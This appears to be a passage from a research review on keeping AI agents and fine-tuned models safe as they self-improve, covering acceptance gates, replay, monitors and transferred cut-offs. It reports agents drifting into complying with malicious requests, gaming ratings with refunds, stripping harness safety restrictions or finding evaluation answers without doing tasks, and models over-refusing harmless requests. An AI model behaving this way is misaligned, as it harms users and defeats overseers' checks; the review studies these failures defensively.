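Gao and colleagues compared TRUST, their rule for limiting the share of bad updates among those accepted, with the greedy rule, PACE and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agents could make 20 kinds of edit to their own reasoning, memory, workflow and task routing. The tasks came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, and APPS, which contains programming problems. The researchers used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Each run had 30 rounds, with 200 tasks for decisions and 300 for the audit.

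The table averages the results over the six combinations of benchmark and model. The last column gives the largest fall from an earlier best score.

| Rule | Accepted updates that weren't improvements | Improvements missed | Final gain (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 49% | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 92% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 86% | 24.8 | 0.05 |
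| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 99% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise the drop from 45.59% to 2.78%, but PACE did at least as well on that measure. The reported standard errors imply that false acceptances occurred in only two of TRUST's 30 runs and one of PACE's, too few to rank the rules. TRUST was better at finding improvements and finished ahead of PACE in all six combinations.

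TRUST's advantage over the greedy rule in final score is small, and the greedy rule scored higher in two combinations. The better reason to prefer TRUST is the agent's performance while it is still learning. With DeepSeek on the programming problems, the largest drop under the greedy rule averaged 8.5 points. People who use the agent during such a drop get the worse version until a later update repairs it.

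TRUST missed most of the improvements but still achieved the highest average gain, likely because large improvements pass easily and later proposals repeat some of the rejected changes.

The Statistical Gödel Machine did poorly partly because it requires evidence of improvement, whereas TRUST only has to rule out a loss of 10 points or more. The Hoeffding test assumes nothing about the scores except their range. Even with all 200 tasks and the full 5% error rate for a single decision, it would accept only an update that scored at least 17 points higher than the incumbent. A 10-point margin would lower that threshold to about seven points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of TRUST's advantage comes from limiting the share of errors instead of the chance of any error. Gao and colleagues would have to give all the rules the same margin to measure that.

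Experiments on HotpotQA with DeepSeek varied TRUST's settings. Without a correction for reusing the same tasks, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements. That share fell to 10% with the standard correction and to zero with a correction three times as strong. These are averages over few runs, but they suggest that reusing tasks is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

### A gate that accepted nothing

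Sengupta built a similar test into a larger software agent and tried it on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in public Python projects. Each configuration ran once. Using GPT-5.5, the agent solved 29 tasks when all its learning methods were off and 36 when only the acceptance gate was on. But the gate had accepted no edits, so both runs used essentially the same agent and the difference of seven tasks was chance.

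Sengupta points this out, and it also weakens the paper's main result. The full system solved 34 tasks, five more than the control, a smaller difference than the one that arose by chance. The full system also ran without the gate, because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other learning methods combined. Sengupta calls it an open conjecture whether the published guarantees hold when the methods are combined in an agent that produces its own data. The experiment can't settle this, because the gate never accepted anything that anyone could check.

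### What testing costs

PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine used nearly nine times as many as its simple baseline. This difference comes mainly from the baselines. ZayxShawn's greedy rule tries every proposal on all 40 problems, so a test that can stop early saves evaluations. The simple rule of Wu and colleagues uses eight cases, while their confirmation test may use 1,024.

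The burden also depends on how long each test case takes. In the image experiment, the two confirmation tests took about a minute of computing after four hours of training. An agent that repairs software may need many minutes for one case, although writing the proposed edit takes little time. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go.

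### Accuracy is a different target from safety

All four studies accept or reject updates based on task performance, and none measures harm. An edit that tells an agent to answer every question directly and never hesitate, for example, might raise its maths score but also make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. Further learning can reduce refusals even without such an instruction. Any of these rules could accept the edit, and the audit would count it as a success.

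The experiments have other limits. The largest model tested in PACE has 3 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues used only two models. Thirty rounds are few for an agent that may change itself hundreds of times. The audit tasks also come from the same benchmarks as the acceptance tasks, so the results don't show whether a decision that is good for one kind of task is good for another. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that choosing edits by measured performance can make an agent forget earlier abilities. An audit on the current benchmark would miss this if only another benchmark tested the forgotten ability.

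Some researchers have begun to use safety results in the self-improvement loop. *SafeEvolve* (2026) proposes edits in response to safety failures from earlier runs. It changes one part of the harness at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, so developers can attribute a change in behaviour to a particular edit. It also stores the information needed to undo the edit.

A single safety metric can still be misleading. *SHE* (2026) found that updates to two protective frameworks, LlamaFirewall and SafeHarness, could lower the attack success rate but also make the agent less safe when nobody was attacking it, or less useful under attack. An acceptance rule based only on this rate would miss these losses.

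### Gating on a rare harm

Replacing accuracy with a harm rate would not make these rules adequate for safety, because their settings suit large and frequent differences. TRUST's 10-point margin could let a harm rate rise from 1% to almost 11% in one update. Its two-point allowance for reused tasks is twice a 1% limit on the harm rate. A developer would need a much smaller margin, a fixed limit on the harm rate, and tests using dangerous requests that had not influenced the update.

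The test sets would also have to be larger. A version that gives harmful answers to one in 50 dangerous requests has a 45% chance of giving none in a test of 40 such requests. Suppose the current version and the update each fail on 0.5% of dangerous requests, but on different ones, and the developer wants to rule out an increase of 0.5 percentage points. A paired test with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of accepting this equally safe update needs about 2,500 requests.

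The choice of test matters even more here than it does for accuracy. The general Hoeffding formula that Wu and colleagues give would require about 720,000 requests in the same situation, because it doesn't account for how rarely the two versions disagree. A rule designed for accuracy could therefore require impractically many requests for rare harms, even though its guarantee would still be correct.

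Developers can reduce the number of test cases they need by testing with deliberate attacks. If both versions failed on 10% of the attacks and their results differed on 10%, about 250 attacks would be enough to rule out an increase of five percentage points in the failure rate. But the result would apply only to those attacks, and the developer would still have to work out what it meant for ordinary use.

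Accuracy should remain part of the decision, since an agent that refuses everything would meet a limit on harmful answers. The developer can require an update to pass both a safety test and an accuracy test. Adding the accuracy test can't raise an unsafe update's chance of acceptance, so the developer doesn't have to divide the 5% error allowance between the two tests.

Severity needs separate treatment because an average harm rate counts a rude reply and a leaked password file equally unless the developer weights them differently. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend basing release decisions on the agent's actions as well as its final results, for example by counting violations of its constraints. An attempt to open a forbidden file would then count even if it failed. Such near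 misses are probably more common than leaks and so easier to measure, but somebody would have to check that fewer near misses mean fewer leaks.

Evaluators may also have to change the unit they test. One accepted update can alter both an agent's memory and its tools, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that treating the update as indivisible hides which lasting change matters for safety. For instance, if an update saves customers' addresses to memory and adds an email tool, evaluators should test what the agent does with both, including in later sessions.

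The safeguards, like the acceptance rule, need protection from the agent's edits. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to rewrite its harness may remove the harness's safety restrictions, or find the answers during evaluation without doing the task. The system's designers put their safeguards in parts that the agent couldn't modify, and they recommend that people review the rewritten code before using it.

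## Experiments on whether safety survives further learning

An acceptance rule based only on task scores does not limit a system's harm rate. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how much the harm rate changes when a developer trains a language model on one harmless task after another without enforcing a safety floor. They trained two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to complete computer code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

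The model received 240 dangerous requests before training and again after each task, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The share of harmful answers is called the attack success rate, although these were direct requests with no attempt to trick the model. The table shows the rate after the third task for all six task orders.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
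| None (original model) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

The rate of harmful answers rose in every order, to an average of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The original Llama would have met a limit of 10% harmful answers, but none of the six versions made from it would have. In a smaller check on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

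Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 47.7% of the requests when it learned science questions last, compared with 22.1% when it learned code last. When it learned science first, its rate rose only to 10.4%, so the science task isn't simply worse for safety than the others. A developer who tested the science data on the original Llama could have judged it nearly harmless, then used it as the third update and ended up with a rate four or five times as high. Testing each dataset separately therefore doesn't show how a sequence of them will affect safety.

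Testing only the final version can also miss the least safe one. In one task order, Mistral's rate reached 72.9% after the second task and fell to 57.9% after the third. Safety can also decline without varied tasks. Training on three parts of a single set of code examples, one after another, raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

Training seems to have made the models more compliant in general. The original Llama refused 72.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, and after training on the three tasks it refused an average of 12.3%. Its task scores also improved, so someone who tracked only those scores and complaints about needless refusals would have considered every update a success.

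### Supplied refusals or the original model's outputs

Developers can try to prevent this loss by replay, mixing some older material into each round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to every task, consisting of 350 dangerous requests answered with refusals and 150 harmless requests answered helpfully.

A model can learn from these examples in two ways. It can learn to produce the supplied answers, or it can learn to keep its outputs close to those of the original model, meaning the scores that the original gave to every possible next piece of text. The training minimises

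task error + β × error on the supplied answers + α × distance from the original outputs,

where α and β are each 0 or 1. This gives four combinations, shown here as averages over three of the six orders. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refuses.

| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, over-refusal |
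|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

With the supplied answers, Mistral's attack success rate ended 51.1 points below the original model's, but its over-refusal rate ended 53.4 points above. Matching the original outputs lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Matching preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths, so it suits a model that already meets the safety floor. It can't bring a model close to a strict floor if, like Mistral, the model gave harmful answers to half of the dangerous requests from the start.

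A limit on harmful answers therefore needs a limit on over-refusal beside it. A developer who limited only harmful answers would choose the supplied answers and get a version of Mistral that refuses two thirds of these harmless requests, while one who limited only over-refusal would choose training on the tasks alone. If the developer allowed at most 10% harmful answers and at most 20% over-refusal, none of the ten versions in the table would meet both limits.

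An over-refusal test needs to include enough requests that the original model doesn't already refuse, so that an increase can show up. On the difficult requests used in the table, the supplied answers raised Llama's over-refusal by only 4.8 points, because it already refused nearly three quarters of them. On an easier set, its over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. A developer who used only the difficult set could easily have concluded that the remedy had little effect on Llama's over-refusal.

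Changing the replayed examples to an equal mix of dangerous and harmless requests lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised its attack success rate by one to six points. This was tested in only two orders. The tradeoff looks good for many uses, but over-refusal was still about 50%.

Task scores don't show these differences in safety. Mistral averaged between 53 and 54 out of 100 on code after all four kinds of training, although the attack success rate ranged from 1% to 70%.

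### Distance from the original model is a poor substitute

Developers might hope to avoid repeated safety tests by measuring how far a model has moved from its approved version, as in the "drift bounds" that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one such measure, based on a model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal activity on dangerous requests and on harmless ones. They compared this direction before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change.

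For Mistral, similarity to the original model was 0.74 after training on the tasks alone and 0.72 after training with the supplied answers. One version gave harmful answers to 70% of dangerous requests and the other to 1%, but a drift bound based on this measure would have treated them alike. Other measures of distance may work better, but someone would first have to show that they follow the harm rate.

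### Starting from a model that already refuses

Matching outputs worked much better in an earlier study. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on one further task. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average attack success rate over three sets of dangerous requests was 66.0% for maths, 46.4% for code and 6.2% for judging whether film reviews were positive. When they also made the model match its earlier outputs on stored safety examples, the rate stayed at 0.7% or below for every task. Performance on the tasks fell by one to three points.

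The two studies' results probably differ because Alssum and colleagues had just taught their model to refuse, so the outputs it had to match were mostly safe, while Mistral's original outputs were often unsafe.

Alssum and colleagues also tested the methods with new training data that was 10% harmful, as could happen if a company lets customers upload their own data. Matching stored outputs kept the attack success rate between 1.7% and 5.9%, but the model refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another method, which needs no stored safety examples, kept the model's internal states on the customer's data close to their earlier values. It was similarly safe and refused at most 3% of harmless requests, so it looked like the best choice at this level of contamination. When the harmful share rose to 20%, however, its attack success rate on the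 maths task jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%, while the rate for matching stored outputs rose only to 3.5%. Developers should therefore test with more harmful data than they expect, because a method that works at one level may fail at twice that level.

### Correcting a model when it crosses a line

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines a restriction on training with a monitor. The method estimates which changes to the added weights would most affect refusals, then removes most of those changes from each training step. For example, if a step would move two weights by 3 and 4, and safety depended only on the second, a strict version of the method would change only the first. Unlike the box of safe weights described earlier, this method comes with no proof that the model stays safe.

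After each task, the monitor sends the model 200 dangerous requests. If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original model's, the developer trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task, tests it again, and repeats this once if necessary. Always comparing with the original model protects against bio-creep in the refusal rate.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code. Their safety score averages the refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 91.4 to 43.6, while SafeAnchor, which combines restrictions on training with a monitor, lowered it to 85.2. The restrictions provided most of the protection, and the monitor added 1.5 points. The monitor triggered a correction after three of 15 rounds of training, and one block of extra steps was enough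 each time.

SafeAnchor slowed the decline but did not stop it. When finance and general science were added to the sequence, the overall score fell to 81.6, a loss of about two points per task. That is below the paper's threshold for correction, 86.83, even though the monitor was working. The monitor checks only refusals, while the overall score also covers truthfulness and bias. The paper obscures this difference by calculating the threshold from the starting value of the overall score. A developer who wants to keep the overall score above a minimum has to monitor that score.

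A monitor that tests 200 requests also makes mistakes. If a model's true refusal rate has fallen to 85%, it still has roughly a one-in-four chance of refusing at least 174 of 200 randomly chosen requests and avoiding correction. The safety score doesn't measure over-refusal, so it can't show whether SafeAnchor avoids the problem that the supplied answers caused in Mistral.

The order of the tasks mattered little in this study. Ordinary fine-tuning ended with a score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. This doesn't contradict Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, because this study used different tasks and two thirds of its score measured something other than refusals. A developer still can't assume that the order is unimportant.

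### Agents that learn through memory, tools and workflows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model than those in the fine-tuning experiments. For three rounds, the agent worked on real software bugs and stored the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed the same. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For about a quarter of the requests after the three rounds, the agent apparently tried to help but produced nothing harmful.

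In another experiment, a program tried to improve an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps by which it answers a request, by selecting workflows that scored well on ordinary coding problems. In the winning workflow, the agent wrote three answers and combined them into one. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which is sensible for ordinary programming questions, but the most detailed answer to a dangerous question is also the most harmful. A reviewer reading the new workflow would probably not have been alarmed. The result is a real case of the risk that the previous section described for rules that test only accuracy.

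Agents that write and reuse their own tools can also apply a tool that suits one task to another where it is unsafe. One agent made a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. In 25 pairs of tasks designed to reveal such problems, agents built on eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. Unlike the other two experiments, this one didn't compare behaviour before and after learning, so it shows how often the problem occurs in difficult cases but not how much learning added to it.

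Safety can decline gradually or collapse. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined steadily over 200 training steps when models trained themselves on tasks they had invented. In a simulated customer-service agent with a memory, safety was stable for 50 rounds but fell sharply by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test requests at a time, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. But if they had tested only at rounds 50 and 100, the agent would have kept granting refunds for at least 40 rounds before anyone noticed.

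Simple repairs worked only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in the workflow lowered harmful answers from 83.1% to 77.5%. Deleting the stored strategies should return the coding agent to its original refusal rate of 99.4%, measured before it had stored any, but would also erase what it had learned about fixing bugs.

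### Whether the stored experience is the cause

A memory lengthens a model's input, and long inputs can themselves worsen a model's behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* separates the effect of length from the effect of the experience stored in the memory. The researchers gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on dangerous tasks in a web browser, with other online tools and in a simulated household. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons. For GPT-4o in the browser, it rose from 37% to 50%. Some of the individual increases were small enough to be chance, but chance wouldn't produce an increase in every comparison.

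For five of the models, the researchers then replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate in the browser was 51% with experience it collected as it went along and 38% with the extra instructions. Across the five models and two sets of tests, the extra instructions changed the rate by no more than about three points in either direction. The content of the experience was therefore the main cause of the change in the rate.

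The researchers read the cases in which experience had made a safe response unsafe and found that most of the memories contained ordinary task instructions, such as opening a container and putting something inside. An agent that has stored many examples of completing tasks and none of declining them is more likely to act. Retrieving more memories at once made the effect stronger. Most of the damage came early and persisted, and safety continued to decline in runs of up to 800 steps.

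Storing refusals in memory reduced harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Replay produced the same trade-off in Mistral, so retraining can't be its only cause. Developers who protect an agent through its memory also need a limit on over-refusal.

### Tracing single failures to what the agent learned

An average rate can show that learning made an agent less safe, but not which lesson caused a particular failure. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) try to identify that lesson using a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of the benchmark's 48 task sequences, the agent works through five ordinary tasks and may update one part of itself: its standing instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools. The researchers then switch learning off and give it five safety tests. A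 second agent, identical except that it never learned, takes the same tests.

In one example, feedback on an early task leads an agent to adopt a rule that helps with that task. The agent later applies the rule too broadly and discloses access information that the recipient doesn't need, while the agent without the rule keeps the information private. If only the agent that learned fails a test, another language model examines the record and judges whether an earlier update contributed to the failure. Das and colleagues found such failures for all three models they tested and all three kinds of update. In all but one case, the agents that learned also completed more of the tasks.

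These failure rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept only safety tests that the agent without learning had passed, then rewrote each test up to five times to look for a version that only the agent that learned failed. Suppose learning had no effect and both agents failed 10% of tests at random. Each attempt would have a 9% chance of producing a test that only the agent that learned failed, and five attempts would have about a 38% chance of producing at least one. The model that judges the cause has to reject all these accidental cases, so the results depend heavily on its accuracy.

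The search is still a good way to discover what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often failures happen. To estimate that, the researchers would have to choose the tests in advance and run both agents on each one many times.

### When the task changes and the safety rule doesn't

In reinforcement learning, developers can build a safety limit into the training itself. The agent earns rewards for its task and pays a penalty for unsafe events, and the penalty adjusts as it learns:

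new penalty = old penalty + step × (rate of unsafe events − limit).

The penalty grows while the agent is above the limit and shrinks while it is below, much like the moving cut-off described earlier. This can work well as long as the task stays the same. When the task changes, violations can rise sharply even though the limit has not changed.

Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed at most one collision per 100 trips. In a warehouse with wide aisles it has 0.5 per 100 trips, which is below the limit, so the penalty for collisions slowly shrinks. The robot then moves to a warehouse with narrow aisles, where its usual speed causes six collisions per 100 trips. The penalty starts to grow only after collisions have happened. If the robot needs 200 trips to learn to slow down, it has 12 collisions where the rule allows two. But if it made 2,000 trips in the first warehouse, with ten collisions,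 its total is 22 in 2,200 trips, or exactly one per 100, so its average over all trips never exceeded the limit.

Adapting the limit could reduce the jump. After a change of task, the robot would train against a stricter working limit, such as 0.2 collisions per 100 trips, and return to the normal one as evidence about the new warehouse came in. It would work more slowly for a while, and somebody would have to tell it about the move, because a robot that detects the change from its own collisions reacts too late. Loosening the limit because the new task is harder would make training smoother, but it is dangerous because it removes the safety floor. The floor should therefore stay fixed outside the training process, and only the working limit should change.

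### Small models, short sequences and simulated users

The fine-tuning experiments used models with two to nine billion parameters. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models revert more strongly to the behaviour they had before safety training, so results from small models could be too optimistic. The memory experiments included much larger models and showed the same kind of loss, but they tested a different way of learning.

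The sequences were also short. The longest in the fine-tuning studies had five rounds of training, which Cursor would complete in about a day at its fastest pace of releasing new versions of Composer. If SafeAnchor kept losing two points per task, its safety score would be near 72 after ten tasks, but nobody has tested whether the decline continues, levels off or speeds up.

None of these systems learned from live users. When a system refuses a request, some users rephrase it, some complain and some leave, so an over-cautious version might drift back towards compliance, as the imaginary CodeBot did. A fixed list of test requests can't reproduce these reactions. A trial with real users could, but if it included a comparison group without protection, researchers would have to give that group a version they expected to become less safe.

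## Experiments that move a threshold to new data or a new task

The experiments so far changed the system and kept the test the same. A developer can also use the same system on different data or a different task, for instance by choosing a cut-off on one dataset and applying it to another. The guarantees behind such cut-offs no longer hold when the population changes, but the harm rate doesn't necessarily rise. Experiments can measure how much it changes in particular cases.

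### Between sums and word problems

Language models often solve maths problems in written steps, and several correct steps may come before the first mistake. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for keeping those correct steps. A program gives each step a risk score. The method keeps every step before the first one that scores above a cut-off, and sends the rest for checking. With a cut-off of 0.16 and scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05, it keeps the first two steps. The method fails if any kept step is wrong, and the researchers chose the cut-off so that this should happen in at most 5% of solutions.

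One experiment used two datasets, Arithmetic (long sums with brackets) and GSM8K (school word problems). With a cut-off chosen on the same dataset, the failure rate averaged 4.3% on Arithmetic and 5.1% on GSM8K. The experiment then fitted everything on one dataset and applied it to the other.

| Fitted on | Used on | Solutions with an error in the kept part | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 14.8% | 69.9% |
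| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 5.1% | 69.0% |

The second result is less of a near-success than it looks, because the failure rate could not have been much higher. Only 8.3% of the Arithmetic solutions contain an error, so a rule that kept every step would fail 8.3% of the time. The moved threshold also discarded correct steps. Rules fitted on Arithmetic itself kept between 77.5% and 97.5% of the steps, depending on how the researchers scored them, and failed less often.

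The first result is worse partly because GSM8K contains more mistakes: 7.3% of its steps are wrong, compared with 3.4% in Arithmetic. Only 8.3% of Arithmetic solutions are faulty, so a rule can let errors through in about six out of ten of them and still meet a 5% limit on all solutions. A rule that lenient stays within the limit only while faulty solutions are rare.

Cheung and colleagues moved the scoring program together with the cut-off, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two failed. They could find out by testing all four combinations of scoring program and cut-off on each dataset. For example, if the GSM8K scoring program worked well on GSM8K with the Arithmetic cut-off, the failure would be due to the scoring program that was moved.

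A threshold can also fail within a single dataset. When one threshold was used for the whole Arithmetic dataset, the failure rate was 2.3% on the simplest of four problem levels and 7.3% on the most complex.

### Sixteen moves to harder data

Kotte tested cut-offs on models that pick out names in text or answer questions. Kotte set the cut-offs for names on news articles and applied them unchanged to social media posts and Wikipedia. The cut-offs for questions were set on a trivia collection and applied to questions people had typed into Google. The cut-offs were supposed to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of the answers a model gave. Across six models, 14 of the 16 transfers exceeded that limit.

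Kotte then adjusted the cut-off after each case with the rule described earlier, which tightens it after an error and relaxes it otherwise. The limit still failed in 14 of 16 transfers at each of seven step sizes. The table gives the results for the transfer from news to social media with a step size of 0.01.

| Model | Errors if it answered everything | Errors among answers, fixed cut-off | Errors among answers, moving cut-off | Withheld, moving cut-off |
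|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 53% | 52% | 53% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 4B | 49% | 0% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50% | 46% | 49% | 4% |
| Ministral, 8B | 44% | 19% | 14% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 45% | 37% | 43% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 40% | 67% | 0% | 100% |

The two zeros aren't really successes. With a fixed cut-off, Gemma withheld almost every answer. Once the cut-off could move, it loosened until Gemma answered 97% of cases and got about half of them wrong. The 72B model, by contrast, passed by answering nothing. The same two models produced the only passes on Wikipedia, for the same reason.

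The moving cut-off works poorly here because a withheld answer counts as harmless. Its target is therefore errors in 10% of all cases, which is much weaker than errors in 10% of the answers given. On Wikipedia, Ministral withheld 92% of its answers and got 19% of the rest wrong, so errors occurred in only 1.5% of all cases, but a user who received an answer faced almost twice the permitted 10% risk.

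These transfers are weaker evidence that sound thresholds fail on new data than the count of 14 suggests. The models would have been wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so by Kotte's formula any method had to withhold between a third and four fifths of them to meet the limit. Kotte also reports that at a 10% limit, almost no combination of model and score could be certified on names or questions, even when the dataset stayed the same. Adjusting the cut-off worked much better under milder change. When Kotte split datasets by their original order to imitate gradual drift, the fixed cut-off exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 settings and the moving one in only one.

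Only one method, a monitor, stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. It is given the correct answer to every case, including those it withheld, and releases answers only when the accumulated evidence supports the limit. On easier data it released 65% to 97% of answers, though some of those results used a limit of 40%. On the 16 transfers it can't have released more than about 18% to 67%, because the models were wrong too often. The monitor is more suitable for a trial period than for permanent use, because anyone who already has the correct answer to every case has little need for the model.

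### Medical summaries and the value of a margin

The most encouraging transfers come from *CARE*, the safety layer for AI-written medical summaries. One part of it searches the source document for important facts that the summary left out and highlights them for a doctor. It is meant to leave at most 15% of these omissions unhighlighted on average. The researchers set cut-offs on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four, giving 20 transfers. The table shows the percentage of omissions left unhighlighted, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

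| Cut-offs from | Consultations | Hospital stays | Chest X-rays | Discharge notes | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Discharge notes | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Research articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Nineteen of the 20 transfers stayed within the 15% limit, and the other, from discharge notes to hospital stays, exceeded it by half a percentage point. The researchers credit the safety margin in their method, which requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 15%. This requirement left the rates at 2.1% to 10.3% on the datasets where they had set the cut-offs. Using the cut-offs from chest X-rays doubled the rate on consultations from 5.2% to 10.4%, which was still within the limit. The same increase would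 have put a system calibrated just under the limit over it.

The table also helps explain why success in one direction is little evidence of success in the other. Suppose two datasets use the same score, a stricter cut-off never lets more harm through, and each dataset's own cut-off only just meets the limit. If dataset A's cut-off is stricter, it will also be safe on dataset B, but B's cut-off will generally be too lenient for A. A developer who knows only that A's cut-off worked on B therefore has reason to worry about using B's cut-off on A.

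*CARE*'s results mostly follow this pattern. For eight of the ten pairs of datasets, applying one dataset's cut-offs to the other raised the rate of missed omissions in one direction and lowered it in the other. For the remaining two pairs, the rate fell in both directions. That can happen because *CARE* uses two cut-offs, one for how important a sentence is and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out, so neither dataset has to have the stricter value for both.

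These 20 transfers cover only omissions. *CARE*'s other part, which flags invented statements in the summary, has a smaller margin below the same 15% limit. On three of the five datasets, it missed at least one invented statement in 12% to 13% of documents. When the researchers set its cut-off on short discharge notes and used it on long ones, the rate rose to 17.5%. When they did the reverse, it was 8.5%. A long document gives the system more chances to miss something, and one miss is enough for the document to count as a failure.

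### Meeting the limit by doing nothing

On chest X-rays, cut-offs from the other four datasets reduced missed omissions to between 0.4% and 0.6%, compared with 2.1% under the dataset's own cut-offs. This is safer than required, but a doctor probably has to read more highlighted sentences. *CARE* calls the transferred cut-offs inefficient for this reason.

In an extreme case, the system passes all its work to people. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studies this problem in network security. A language model reads an alert about an attack and either names the attacker's technique or leaves the alert to a human analyst. The limit applies to wrong labels as a share of all alerts, which breaks down as

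share wrongly labelled = share acted on × share of those that are wrong.

A system can meet any limit by acting on no alerts. It can also meet a 5% limit by acting on 5% of alerts and getting all of them wrong.

A transferred cut-off can have this effect without anyone intending it. Li's system acts only if exactly one technique scores above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6, and on the old network the model usually gives one technique 0.9 and the others very little. On a new network it gives three techniques 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No technique reaches 0.6, so every alert goes to an analyst and the rate of wrong labels is zero. A cut-off of 0.15 would also send every alert to an analyst, because all three techniques would score above it.

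In Li's main results, each dataset had its own cut-off, but usefulness still varied widely at the same limit. With a limit of 5%, Gemma-2 labelled 83.1% of alerts correctly on one dataset, 51.6% on another and 6.3% on a third. On the third, it also labelled 3.6% of alerts wrongly, which is within the limit. But it labelled only about 10% of alerts in total, so more than a third of its labels were wrong. An analyst who trusted those labels because the system had met its limit would be misled.

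Cheung and colleagues found similar variation when they chose a new cut-off for each of six datasets. The failure rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.1%, but the share of steps kept ranged from 21.8% to 97.2%. In the dataset with the lowest share, 96.4% of the solutions contained an error, so there were fewer steps to keep.

Li addresses this by requiring the system to act on a minimum share of cases. If it acts on at least 80% of alerts and wrongly labels at most 5% of all alerts, it labels at least 75% of all alerts correctly, and at most 6.25% of its labels are wrong (5% divided by 80%). If the minimum were 50%, up to 10% of its labels could be wrong.

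A developer can check the minimum without knowing any correct answers, by counting how often the system acts. With 1,288 alerts, Li's formula gives 90% confidence that the true share is at most three percentage points below the measured one. After a move to new data, it is therefore much easier to detect that the system has stopped acting than to find out whether its remaining decisions are safe, which requires labelled cases.

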